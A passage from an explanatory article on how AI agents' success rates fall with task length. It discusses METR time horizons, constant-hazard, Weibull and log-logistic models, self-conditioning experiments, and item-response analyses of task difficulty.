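| 99 percent | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9 percent | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99 percent | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the failure rate to a tenth, so the model can complete ten times as many steps at both success-rate thresholds. For a model that starts at 90 percent, the same gain of 0.9 percentage points increases the number of steps by only about 10 percent.

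The closer a model is to perfect step accuracy, the smaller the improvement it needs to double the length of task it can complete. To go from 512 to 1,024 steps at 50 percent success, step accuracy has to rise from 99.86 to 99.93 percent. A benchmark of single steps would barely show that gain, which is the illusion in the paper's title. Sinha and colleagues offered the formula only as an illustration, and their experiments then showed that step accuracy doesn't stay constant, as the formula assumes it does.

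### Sinha and colleagues' running sum

An agent can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, chooses a bad plan, or makes a slip while carrying out a good one. To isolate slips, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires neither knowledge nor planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

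The researchers measured two kinds of accuracy at each turn. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake up to that point. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If each turn carried the same risk of error, task accuracy would fall exponentially and turn accuracy would stay flat.

They ran the task 100 times on each of seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent on each turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

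Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the failure rate rose rather than staying constant. When the researchers tested the lookup and the addition separately, with no total to remember, the models stayed almost perfect over long runs. Performance declined slowly when the models received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

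### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because the model imitates its own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100.

The researchers found both effects. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy dropped further as the researchers inserted more errors into the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. One explanation they suggest is that language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes most likely continues with another mistake.

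Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks grew longer, but they were no better at handling errors in the history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still declined when the history contained mistakes.

This difference matters for Ord's model because a hazard rate is the chance of failing given no failure so far. If the first mistake ruins a task, a run that has not failed contains no mistakes to imitate, so self-conditioning cannot affect its chance of success. The hazard can then rise only through the effect of length, which the largest models showed little of up to turn 100. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where an agent can make small errors without failing, because each one makes a fatal error more likely.

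By contrast, Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on, which write out intermediate work before they answer, were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the history was wrong, even when all of it was. The researchers suggest two possible causes. Training by trial and error may have rewarded these models for correct answers rather than for continuing the text, and the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

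Simpler remedies worked less well. Telling a model to recheck its previous total didn't solve the problem, because checking introduced new errors and used up space in the conversation. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but this only suits tasks where the older turns no longer matter.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. Among the leading reasoning models of mid-2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the failure rate were constant, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in about 540. But the test checked only the final sum, so it cannot show whether the rate was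 constant.

### Answers that collapse beyond a certain length

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, varied the length of three repetitive tasks. The simplest was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The other two were to add two long numbers and to multiply strings of Pauli operators (symbols from quantum physics that follow a small multiplication table) while keeping track of one overall factor. The researchers tested Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash without tools, usually on 100 problems at each length, and counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right.

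A constant failure rate per step would again produce an exponential curve. The data contradicted it by a wide margin on all 19 curves, each for one model on one version of a task. Accuracy stayed high on short problems and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps. The researchers described the curves with the formula

S(N) = exp(−b × N × a^(N−1))

Here N is the number of steps, b is the failure rate on a one-step problem, and a is the factor by which the average rate per step grows with each step added to the problem. If a is 1, the rate is constant. The fitted values of a were between 1.003 and 1.10. To show the effect of a value slightly above 1, the table compares an example with b = 0.0005 and a = 1.01 to a constant rate that gives the same result at 200 steps.

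| Steps | Rising rate | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96 percent | 83 percent |
| 100 | 87 percent | 70 percent |
| 200 | 48 percent | 48 percent |
| 300 | 5 percent | 34 percent |

Three other formulas with a similar collapse fit about as well, so the data rule out the constant rate but do not show the exact shape of the rise.

Hou and colleagues also measured how steeply success falls without relying on any formula. They divided the difference between the lengths at which a model succeeds 80 and 20 percent of the time by the length at which it succeeds half the time. A constant failure rate always gives 2. Their curves gave 0.61 to 1.55, and METR's log-logistic curve with its typical slope of 0.87 gives about 4.7. Success therefore falls more abruptly on these artificial tasks than under Ord's model, and more gradually on METR's tasks. One likely reason is that every step in an artificial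 task is about equally hard, while METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty even at the same length.

Another test was to split the problems into parts, which should not change a model's success rate if its error rate is constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time on Pauli strings of about 80 operators when it solved them in one piece. This length rose to 136 operators with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less under the same scoring because it often made mistakes when joining the parts, combining two correct halves properly only 82 percent of the time.

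Hou and colleagues scored whole answers, so their experiment does not show where in a long problem the extra errors occur. The model might become more error-prone as it goes along, which would be a rising hazard rate. Or a long problem might make every step riskier from the start, in which case the hazard rate could be constant within each problem but higher in longer ones. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so the model's reply grew ten times as fast as the individual problem.

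Copying can break down just as suddenly. In an experiment reported in *SepSeq* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters correctly copied every list of up to 256 numbers, but only 14 percent of lists with 257 to 512 numbers. If the failure rate per number were constant and 14 percent were the success rate at the middle of that range, the model would have failed on nearly half of the lists with 128 numbers. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that accuracy also fell with length for every frontier model tested. The paper suggests that models may learn a way of copying that works only for a certain range of lengths.

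### Serval's 400-step ledger

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, examined individual steps to find which part of the work fails first. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records one after another. Each record had a short code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to write how many records it had processed so far, convert the code to capitals, add the numbers and copy the string. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two computers, always leaving the model's own answers in the conversation.

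He then calculated a separate hazard rate for each skill, meaning the chance of a first error of that kind at a given step. On the first computer, they developed quite differently:

- The model never lost count in 8,000 steps.
- Errors in the capitals and sums stayed between 0.37 and 0.49 percent per step throughout, although the data do not exclude a moderate rise.
- Errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second.

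If any error of these kinds ended the task, the combined hazard rate would rise from roughly 0.6 to 1.5 percent per step. Self-conditioning does not seem to explain the rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rate for duplicates still rose from about 0.1 to 1.3 percent, though this comparison is based on only eight errors.

Much of the rise came from the task itself getting harder. Repeats separated by 300 records could occur only late in the run, and the model missed many of them. It did no worse in the second half than in the first on codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 records. But it flagged 39 new codes as duplicates in the second half, compared with one in the first, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with. The hazard rate here depends on what each step requires, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the rise.

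The model made no counting errors until Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. It then lost count in all 20 runs on both computers, and on one computer 63 percent of all lines had the wrong count. The irrelevant text had no clear effect on the capitals and sums. Adding a list of the codes seen so far reduced errors with duplicates but also made the model lose count in every run.

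Errors in the counter were not independent. In a follow-up, Serval secretly added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When he stated the correct count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. It restored the correct count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs that had lost count because of irrelevant text, and 4 of those 8 later went wrong again.

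Larger models made far fewer errors with duplicates. Late in the run, the hazard rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 28 times lower than that of the 8-billion one. Unusually, 5 of the 32-billion model's 20 runs failed at something within 25 steps, while 6 never failed. Serval cautions that this pattern needs confirmation, but if it holds up in larger samples, a curve averaged over all runs could show a declining hazard simply because the fragile runs fail early and drop out.

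### What artificial tasks show about real work

These experiments show that a constant failure rate is not a general property of language models, but they provide less evidence about why agents fail on METR's tasks. An agent with a command line can write a short program to add a list of numbers or search for duplicates, so it doesn't have to work through the steps itself. Agents can also repair many of their mistakes on real tasks, whereas the artificial tasks mostly count any mistake as a failure. The clearest evidence that earlier errors make later ones more likely comes from models answering without reasoning, but the leading agents of 2025 and 2026 use reasoning.

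Agents also take fewer steps than these experiments might suggest. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28 steps on SWE-bench (real software bugs), 33 on TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and 10 on BixBench (biological data analysis), with the longest runs reaching 200. At its early failure rate, Serval's small model would get through 30 ledger entries without an error about 83 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because an agent's step is much larger than a ledger entry: it includes reasoning, a command and the computer's response. But it suggests that clerical slips alone are unlikely to account for most failures on hard tasks.

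There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They estimated that this happened in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. These are judgments about runs that had already failed, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it does not know what else to do.

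That possibility leads to a rival explanation of time horizons, in which training data matters more than time. On this view, a task that takes people longer usually makes more separate demands, so it is more likely to include one the agent never learned to meet. An agent that can meet 98 percent of the demands that come up in a field will complete about half of the tasks that make 34 of them. The formula is the same as for step accuracy, but p is now the share of the field's demands that the agent can meet.

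If missing skills cause more failures than slips do, horizons should grow fastest in fields where developers can generate practice material automatically, such as programming and mathematics. Those gains may not carry over to fields such as medical research or robotics. METR measured much shorter horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface, which fits this account, although such tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

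Missing knowledge cannot explain the running-sum results, because the prompt contained everything the models needed. It also doesn't easily explain why the same model does better when it writes out its reasoning, since that adds no training data. In real work, missing knowledge and execution errors probably both cause failures. The artificial tasks exclude missing knowledge by design, so they show that models can fail through execution alone, but not how often agents do.

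METR's data cannot separate the two either, because each task appears at only one length. If longer tasks also require rarer skills, agents will fail at them more often even if their risk of a slip stays constant. Zhao therefore proposes running agents repeatedly on progressively longer portions of the same task, and inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

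## January and February 2026: Weibull fits and Ord's change of view

In December 2025, METR published a result on its own tasks that fitted Ord's ratios badly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached 32 minutes at 80 percent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's advantage was mainly on longer tasks.

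Opus 4.5's T50 was nearly 11 times its T80. Under a constant hazard rate, T50 is about three times T80, which would have put T80 at 93 minutes. For earlier models METR had tested, T50 was four to six times T80.

The T50 was very uncertain. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the note's author says they do not know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But even the lower bound of the confidence interval is four times 27 minutes.

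### A curve whose hazard can change

The simplest survival curve after the exponential is the Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last. Its formula is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale, s, is the human time at which the success rate has fallen to about 37 percent. The shape, κ, determines how the hazard rate changes with human time:

hazard rate = (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ−1)

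- If κ = 1, the hazard rate is 1/s at every length, which is Ord's constant-hazard model.
- If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls. Some products behave this way because defective units break early and the rest last for years.
- If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out.

Doubling the human time multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(κ−1), so when κ = 0.6 the rate falls by 24 percent with each doubling. An agent with a one-hour T50 and κ = 0.6 has a hazard rate of 3.6 percent per minute at the one-minute mark, 0.7 percent at one hour and 0.3 percent at eight hours. With a constant hazard and the same T50, the rate would be 1.15 percent throughout.

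This curve is no longer memoryless. If it describes what happens within a single task, the same agent has a 78 percent chance of finishing a four-hour task once it is three hours in, compared with 50 percent under a constant hazard.

### Horizons under the three curves

At the horizon for threshold q, the success rate is q. Taking logarithms of the Weibull formula gives

−ln(q) = (Tq/s)^κ

The same equation holds at 50 percent, with 0.5 in place of q and T50 in place of Tq. Dividing the first equation by the second removes s, and taking the κ-th root leaves

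Tq / T50 = (ln(q) / ln(0.5))^(1/κ)

The bracketed expression is Ord's ratio for a constant hazard, and the Weibull curve raises it to the power 1/κ. When κ is below 1, the horizon for any success rate above 50 percent is a smaller fraction of T50 than under a constant hazard. The table compares the three curves and gives the resulting horizons for an agent whose T50 is one hour.

| Threshold | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.87 |
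|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1/3.1 (19 minutes) | 1/6.6 (9 minutes) | 1/5 (12 minutes) |
| 90 percent | 1/6.6 (9 minutes) | 1/23 (2.6 minutes) | 1/13 (4.7 minutes) |
| 99 percent | 1/69 (52 seconds) | 1/1,160 (3 seconds) | 1/200 (18 seconds) |

To produce Opus 4.5's elevenfold gap between T50 and T80, a Weibull curve would need a κ of about 0.48.

### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in *Peto's Paradox and the Future of AI Agents*. Peto's paradox is about cancer rates in large animals. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it does not get cancer a thousand times as often. This is probably because large animals have evolved better ways to correct errors in their cells. Hamilton asked whether AI agents can also keep failures from accumulating over a long task.

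He fitted both the Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve to the task results of each model and of the people METR had timed. He compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit and penalizes extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters per agent, so the comparison depends only on fit. He also ran a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates all the agents together and so uses the other agents' results to inform the estimates for an agent with little data.

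Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model and for people, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. These values agree with the gaps between T50 and T80 that METR had already published, since a fourfold gap corresponds to a κ of 0.82 and a sixfold gap to 0.63. His fits are still useful evidence against a constant hazard because he estimated κ directly from the task results, not from horizons that METR had read off a log-logistic curve.

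For people, κ was about 0.37. This fits Ord's 2025 observation that people in METR's data succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.37 gives a 22 percent success rate at 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant hazard would give 6.25 percent, but this is an arithmetic error. Twelve hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would give 0.4 percent, and the human results differ from a constant hazard even more than he thought.

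Hamilton interprets his results to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas AI agents keep making random errors. In a February 3 update, after rerunning his analysis on METR's new data, he added that GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 now had about the same scale as people but still a higher κ. He took this as a sign that people correct their errors better.

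That conclusion is shaky. METR's payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up, which adds failures on tasks they could have done. The human data also combine people of different ability, and Ord had pointed out in 2025 that the success rate of such a group declines more slowly than an exponential even if each person has a constant hazard rate. The human curve also cannot be right for short tasks, because with a T50 of 1.5 hours and a κ of 0.37, it gives skilled professionals a 99 percent horizon of 0.06 seconds.

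Hamilton found no visible link between κ and how capable a model was. Better models had a larger scale parameter, which lowers the hazard rate by the same proportion at every task length and lengthens all the horizons by the same factor. This is compatible with METR's finding that T50 and T80 double at the same pace. Doubling the horizons requires developers to halve the hazard rate if it is constant, but to reduce it by only 34 percent if κ = 0.6.

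If κ doesn't change with capability, scaling models up will not make them more like people in this respect, and Hamilton suggests that developers may have to train agents specifically to reduce their hazard rate over time. But he warns against reading too much into the lack of a link between κ and capability, because the data are limited, errors in κ and the scale parameter are correlated, and early models failed so often that their fits are unreliable.

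The Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the log-logistic curve for the other seven. In the hierarchical model, the log-logistic fitted slightly better.

METR later ran a stricter comparison in *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* (2026). It left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and measured how well the curve predicted the results on the missing family. The Weibull and log-logistic curves again did about equally well. A log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, which suggests that most of the apparent differences in slope between models are noise. That would explain why Hamilton found no link between κ and capability.

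### Ord abandons the constant hazard

Ord changed his mind on February 4, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so can never fit worse.

The fourteen models attempted largely the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than fourteen independent results would be. It still makes it unlikely that METR's success curves are exponential. But it doesn't show that the hazard falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a κ below 1, as Zhao later showed formally.

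Ord describes the models' κ values as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of the range Hamilton gives for the leading models. The choice of κ matters most at high thresholds. With κ = 0.9, T99 is about 1/110 of T50, which is about ten times as long as with κ = 0.6 for the same T50.

An agent with a declining hazard succeeds more often than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than its T50, and less often on shorter tasks. The table shows this for an agent with a one-hour T50.

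| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.8 percent | 98.0 percent | 99.4 percent |
| 1 minute | 98.9 percent | 94.2 percent | 97.2 percent |
| 15 minutes | 84 percent | 74 percent | 77 percent |
| 1 hour | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 4 hours | 6.25 percent | 20 percent | 23 percent |
| 8 hours | 0.39 percent | 9 percent | 14 percent |
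| 40 hours | 1 in a trillion | 0.2 percent | 4 percent |

As Ord points out, a lower κ is therefore neither better nor worse overall. If a person with κ = 0.37 and an agent both had a T50 of one hour, the person would complete more eight-hour tasks (22 percent, compared with the agent's 9 percent) but fewer 15-minute tasks (66 percent, compared with 74 percent).

Results on the eight-hour problems in RE-Bench support the change. With the same T50s and κ = 0.6, the Weibull curve predicts success rates of 4 percent for o1, 2 percent for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The observed rates were 7, 11 and 4 percent. The predictions match only loosely, but the constant-hazard model's were wrong by factors of hundreds or thousands.

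### The puzzle of Opus 4.5

Ord had seen Hamilton's preliminary results before METR added Opus 4.5, and he was confident that Opus 4.5 would have a lower, more human κ, which would explain why its T50 was so long but its T80 was ordinary. Hamilton's fit instead gave it a κ similar to that of other agents. Ord was "pretty puzzled by this" and suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy.

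Later analyses support him. Zhao refitted log-logistic curves to METR's data with a different procedure, using only tasks that a model had attempted at least twice. In these fits, Opus 4.5's T50 was about 4 times its T80 on METR's first suite and 5.6 times on the revised suite, close to the usual range. Zhao's T50 was 132 minutes on the first suite, less than half of METR's estimate. On the revised suite it was 294 minutes, while METR (2026) raised its own estimate by 11 percent, to about 320. A result that depends this much on the choice of tasks and method is weak evidence about how one model fails.

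METR's method could also exaggerate the gap. Because METR reads both horizons off one two-parameter curve, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a lower T80, even though it fails no more often on short tasks. Opus 4.5 did unusually well on long tasks. It passed roughly half of those between 4 and 16 hours but only about a quarter of those between 2 and 4 hours, a pattern that no curve falling with task length can reproduce.

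Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve too. The log-logistic curve treats such failures as nearly impossible, so a model that passes only 90 percent of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9 percent can distort the whole fit. To measure this effect, METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6, a successor model, on tasks of under 15 minutes into a success. The model's T80 almost doubled, to over two hours, while its T50 fell from 12 hours to 9. The ratio of T50 to T80 fell from about 10 to about 4, even though the results on longer tasks were unchanged.

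In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep slopes had made all the curves slightly too flat, which raised T50 and lowered T80 for the strongest models. The correction reduced the T50 of recent models by up to 20 percent, so the mistake accounted for only a small part of an elevenfold gap.

### Why the curves part at 99 percent

Ord notes in his post that the Weibull curve puts T99 at about 1/20 of the log-logistic value and that the data do not show which curve is right. The ratio depends on the fitted values. With κ = 0.6 and β = 0.87, the Weibull T99 is about a sixth of the log-logistic one, and the difference reaches a factor of 19 only at 99.9 percent success. Hamilton reports factors of 10 and 100 at very high success rates, but he gives the rate as 99.9 percent for both, apparently by mistake.

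Hamilton found that the two curves give almost the same horizons between 20 and 80 percent success. In the example with a one-hour T50, the 80 percent horizons are 9 and 12 minutes, and the 20 percent horizons are 4.1 and 5 hours. METR's error bars have usually spanned a factor of two in each direction, which is too wide to detect differences this small.

The curves agree in the middle range, where an agent passes some tasks and fails others, because fitting sets each curve's two adjustable parameters largely from the data there. One parameter sets where the curve crosses 50 percent, and the other sets how steeply it falls. No third parameter adjusts the ends separately, so their shape depends on the formula.

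For very short tasks, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to t^κ under the Weibull curve and to t^β under the log-logistic. For that chance to fall to a tenth, the task must be 46 times shorter if κ is 0.6, but only 14 times shorter if β is 0.87. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the task by the same factor again, so the difference compounds.

The two curves are never far apart in percentage points. For a one-minute task, they predict success rates of 94.2 and 97.2 percent, a difference small enough to ignore when estimating an agent's average score. But the first curve predicts about twice as many failures on that task as the second, and a 99 percent horizon depends on the failure rate for tasks the agent almost always completes.

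Hamilton and Ord both lean toward the Weibull curve because they find it a more natural description of how agents fail, although the log-logistic curve fits slightly better. Hamilton objects that the log-logistic makes failure on short tasks practically impossible, whereas even the best systems make occasional random errors. The objection also applies to the Weibull curve, since its predicted success rate approaches 100 percent as tasks get shorter too, only more slowly. One of the alternatives METR tested allows for such errors by capping the success rate at 99.5 percent. It predicted about as well as the Weibull curve, and with that cap no agent has a 99.9 percent horizon.

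Testing agents on a very large number of easy tasks could tell the curves apart. Assuming agents fail about 0.01 percent of the time, Hamilton estimates that this would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent, compared with the 228 in METR's revised suite. At that failure rate, 10,000 tasks produce one failure on average.

Measuring a 99 percent horizon directly would take fewer tasks. METR estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. If the tasks were too similar, they might not include the kind that makes an agent fail in actual use. Hamilton adds that short tasks may differ in kind from long ones, so results on short tasks might not show which curve fits long ones.

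Very long tasks could also help show which curve fits better. An agent with a one-hour T50 would complete about four of a hundred 40-hour tasks under the log-logistic curve and probably none under the Weibull. But METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and having one person complete each of the hundred tasks would take 4,000 hours. The human attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours in total. Agents with a longer T50 would also need proportionally longer tasks. For Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour T50, each task would take a person 480 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

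## 2026: how the spread of task difficulty changes the 80 percent horizon

The Weibull and log-logistic curves both predict an agent's success from human time alone, but tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

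Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length make the success curve flatter and T80 shorter, even if T50 stays the same. Suppose an agent has a T50 of one hour on tasks of average difficulty, with a steep slope of β = 2, which puts its T80 at 30 minutes. Suppose also that only a third of the tasks at each length are of average difficulty. Another third are as easy as average tasks a fifth as long, and the remaining third are as hard as average tasks five times as long.

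| Human time | Easy tasks | Average tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes | 99.8 percent | 96 percent | 46 percent | 80 percent |
| 30 minutes | 99 percent | 80 percent | 14 percent | 64 percent |
| 1 hour | 96 percent | 50 percent | 4 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 hours | 86 percent | 20 percent | 1 percent | 36 percent |

At one hour, the spread doesn't affect the overall success rate, because the agent does 46 percentage points better on easy tasks than on average ones and 46 points worse on hard ones. At 30 minutes, it does only 19 points better on easy tasks, since success can't exceed 100 percent, but 66 points worse on hard ones, so its overall rate is 64 percent. It reaches 80 percent only on tasks of about 13 minutes. The spread therefore raises the ratio of T50 to T80 from 2 to about 4.5.

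Beyond one hour, the easy tasks raise the average success rate more than the hard ones lower it, so the curve also falls more slowly there. A log-logistic curve with the same T50 and T80 as the whole mixture has a slope of 0.92, close to the average of 0.87 on METR's original suite. An agent with a fairly sharp limit to its abilities can therefore produce a success curve nearly as flat as METR's if the tasks vary enough in difficulty.

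### Moss's item-response model

In February 2026, Jonas Moss estimated the size of the spread in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that METR had simplified for its own measurements. Moss's version estimates each student's ability, each question's difficulty, and each question's discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. "What is 3×2?" has low discrimination because everyone gets it right.

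In Moss's version, the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions:

log odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

difficulty = a + b × log(human time) + the task's own deviation

METR's method has no such deviation, so it treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult. METR also fits a separate slope for each AI model, whereas Moss gives each task its own discrimination parameter, as is usual in item-response theory.

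The deviation is easiest to understand as a change in length. For example, a task that takes people 10 minutes might be as hard for AI systems as an average 50-minute task. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and that the factor is roughly 23 for two standard deviations. If the deviations follow a bell curve, about one task in six is at least one standard deviation harder than average for its length, and about one in 40 is at least two. About one in six one-hour tasks would therefore be at least as hard for an AI system as an average task of nearly five hours.

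### Typical and marginal horizons

When tasks of the same length differ this much, an 80 percent horizon can mean two things. Moss calls them typical and marginal:

- The *typical horizon* is the human time at which an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length.
- The *marginal horizon* is the human time at which it has an 80 percent chance of completing a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length.

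In the example above, the typical 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes and the marginal one is 13 minutes. At 50 percent, both are one hour, because the easy and hard tasks cancel out. Moss considers the marginal horizon more useful in practice, since it accounts for all the tasks an agent might face.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical T80 of 21.1 minutes and a marginal T80 of 0.8 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR had reported. He concluded that METR's 80 percent horizons described typical tasks and were about ten times too long for a random one. He estimated a marginal T80 of around 6 minutes for the best models of the time. He admitted that this sounded short, but found it believable because models often need a few attempts to get the details of a request right.

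If all tasks had the same discrimination, the spread in difficulty could make the typical horizon at most about 3.7 times the marginal one, so it cannot by itself explain the 26-fold gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap is widest for an agent that passes every task below a certain difficulty and fails every task above it. Its typical T80 equals its T50, and its marginal T80 is the length at which 80 percent of tasks are easy enough for it to pass. On a bell curve, 80 percent of tasks are less than 0.84 standard deviations harder than average. Each standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 4.7 in task length, which gives the limit of 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7.

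The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in discrimination. On a task with very low discrimination, an agent's chance of success stays fairly close to 50 percent even if the task is short. A modest number of such tasks could keep the average success rate below 80 percent except on tasks that take humans a minute or less.

### METR's replies

Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, replied in a comment on Moss's post that METR's 80 percent horizon is closer to the marginal horizon. METR's regression includes every attempt at every one-hour task, so failures on unusually hard tasks already pull the curve down. He added that METR could not have calculated a typical horizon because it never works out the average difficulty of tasks of a given length.

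Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed. If a model includes a term for the spread in difficulty, a researcher has to average over that spread to predict success on a random task. METR's simpler model has no such term, so the spread flattens its slope. In the example with three kinds of task, METR's method would use only the last column of the table and fit a slope near 0.9, even though the slope for each kind of task is 2.

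Kwa compared three T80 figures for the newest model in Moss's analysis, which he believed was Claude Opus 4.5. They were about 110 minutes by Moss's typical definition, 42 minutes according to METR and 5 minutes by Moss's marginal definition. Kwa expected the true marginal horizon to be longer than METR's figure, because errors in the recorded human times also flatten the curve. METR often has no more than two successful human attempts at a task, and sometimes none.

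Barry's own Bayesian model also used the marginal definition, but its 80 percent horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's, not a tenth of them. He thought his selection of tasks explained part of the increase, since his 50 percent horizons were often longer too. Most of the differences were within the margin of error.

Barry suspected that Moss's marginal horizons were so short because Moss had included tasks whose human times were only estimates. If METR estimates one hour for a task that really takes five, the task looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. Moss's model counts this error as part of the spread in difficulty. Barry treated timed and estimated tasks separately and calculated horizons only for the timed ones.

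Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR's method gives the typical horizon, although his post's summary still contains the claim. He didn't accept that METR's figure was the marginal horizon either, because METR never averages over an explicit spread, and he suggested it might be "something else entirely". He also thought there was so little public data on human times that any estimate of T80 depended heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. The choice of definition matters less for forecasts, because in his model both horizons grow at the same pace and reach a given length only one or two years apart.

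### Human times that nobody measured

Barry's point about estimated times applies to a large part of METR's revised suite. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the human time for 29 percent of its 228 tasks because METR had too few valid timings or none. The share is much higher among long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced the revised suite, states that people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

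In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), Barry measured the size of the errors. He looked at how much times varied between people who had completed the same task, and compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. He found that about 80 percent of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true time, and 80 percent of estimates within a factor of four.

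Errors of this size account for some of the spread Moss found. If his factor of 4.7 applies to all tasks, removing these errors would reduce it to about 3.1 for tasks with an estimated time and to about 4.2 for tasks that two people completed. Most of the spread would therefore be real variation in difficulty. Tomas Korenblit later refitted Moss's model, treating the human times as uncertain, and reported that assuming larger errors in the estimates changed little.

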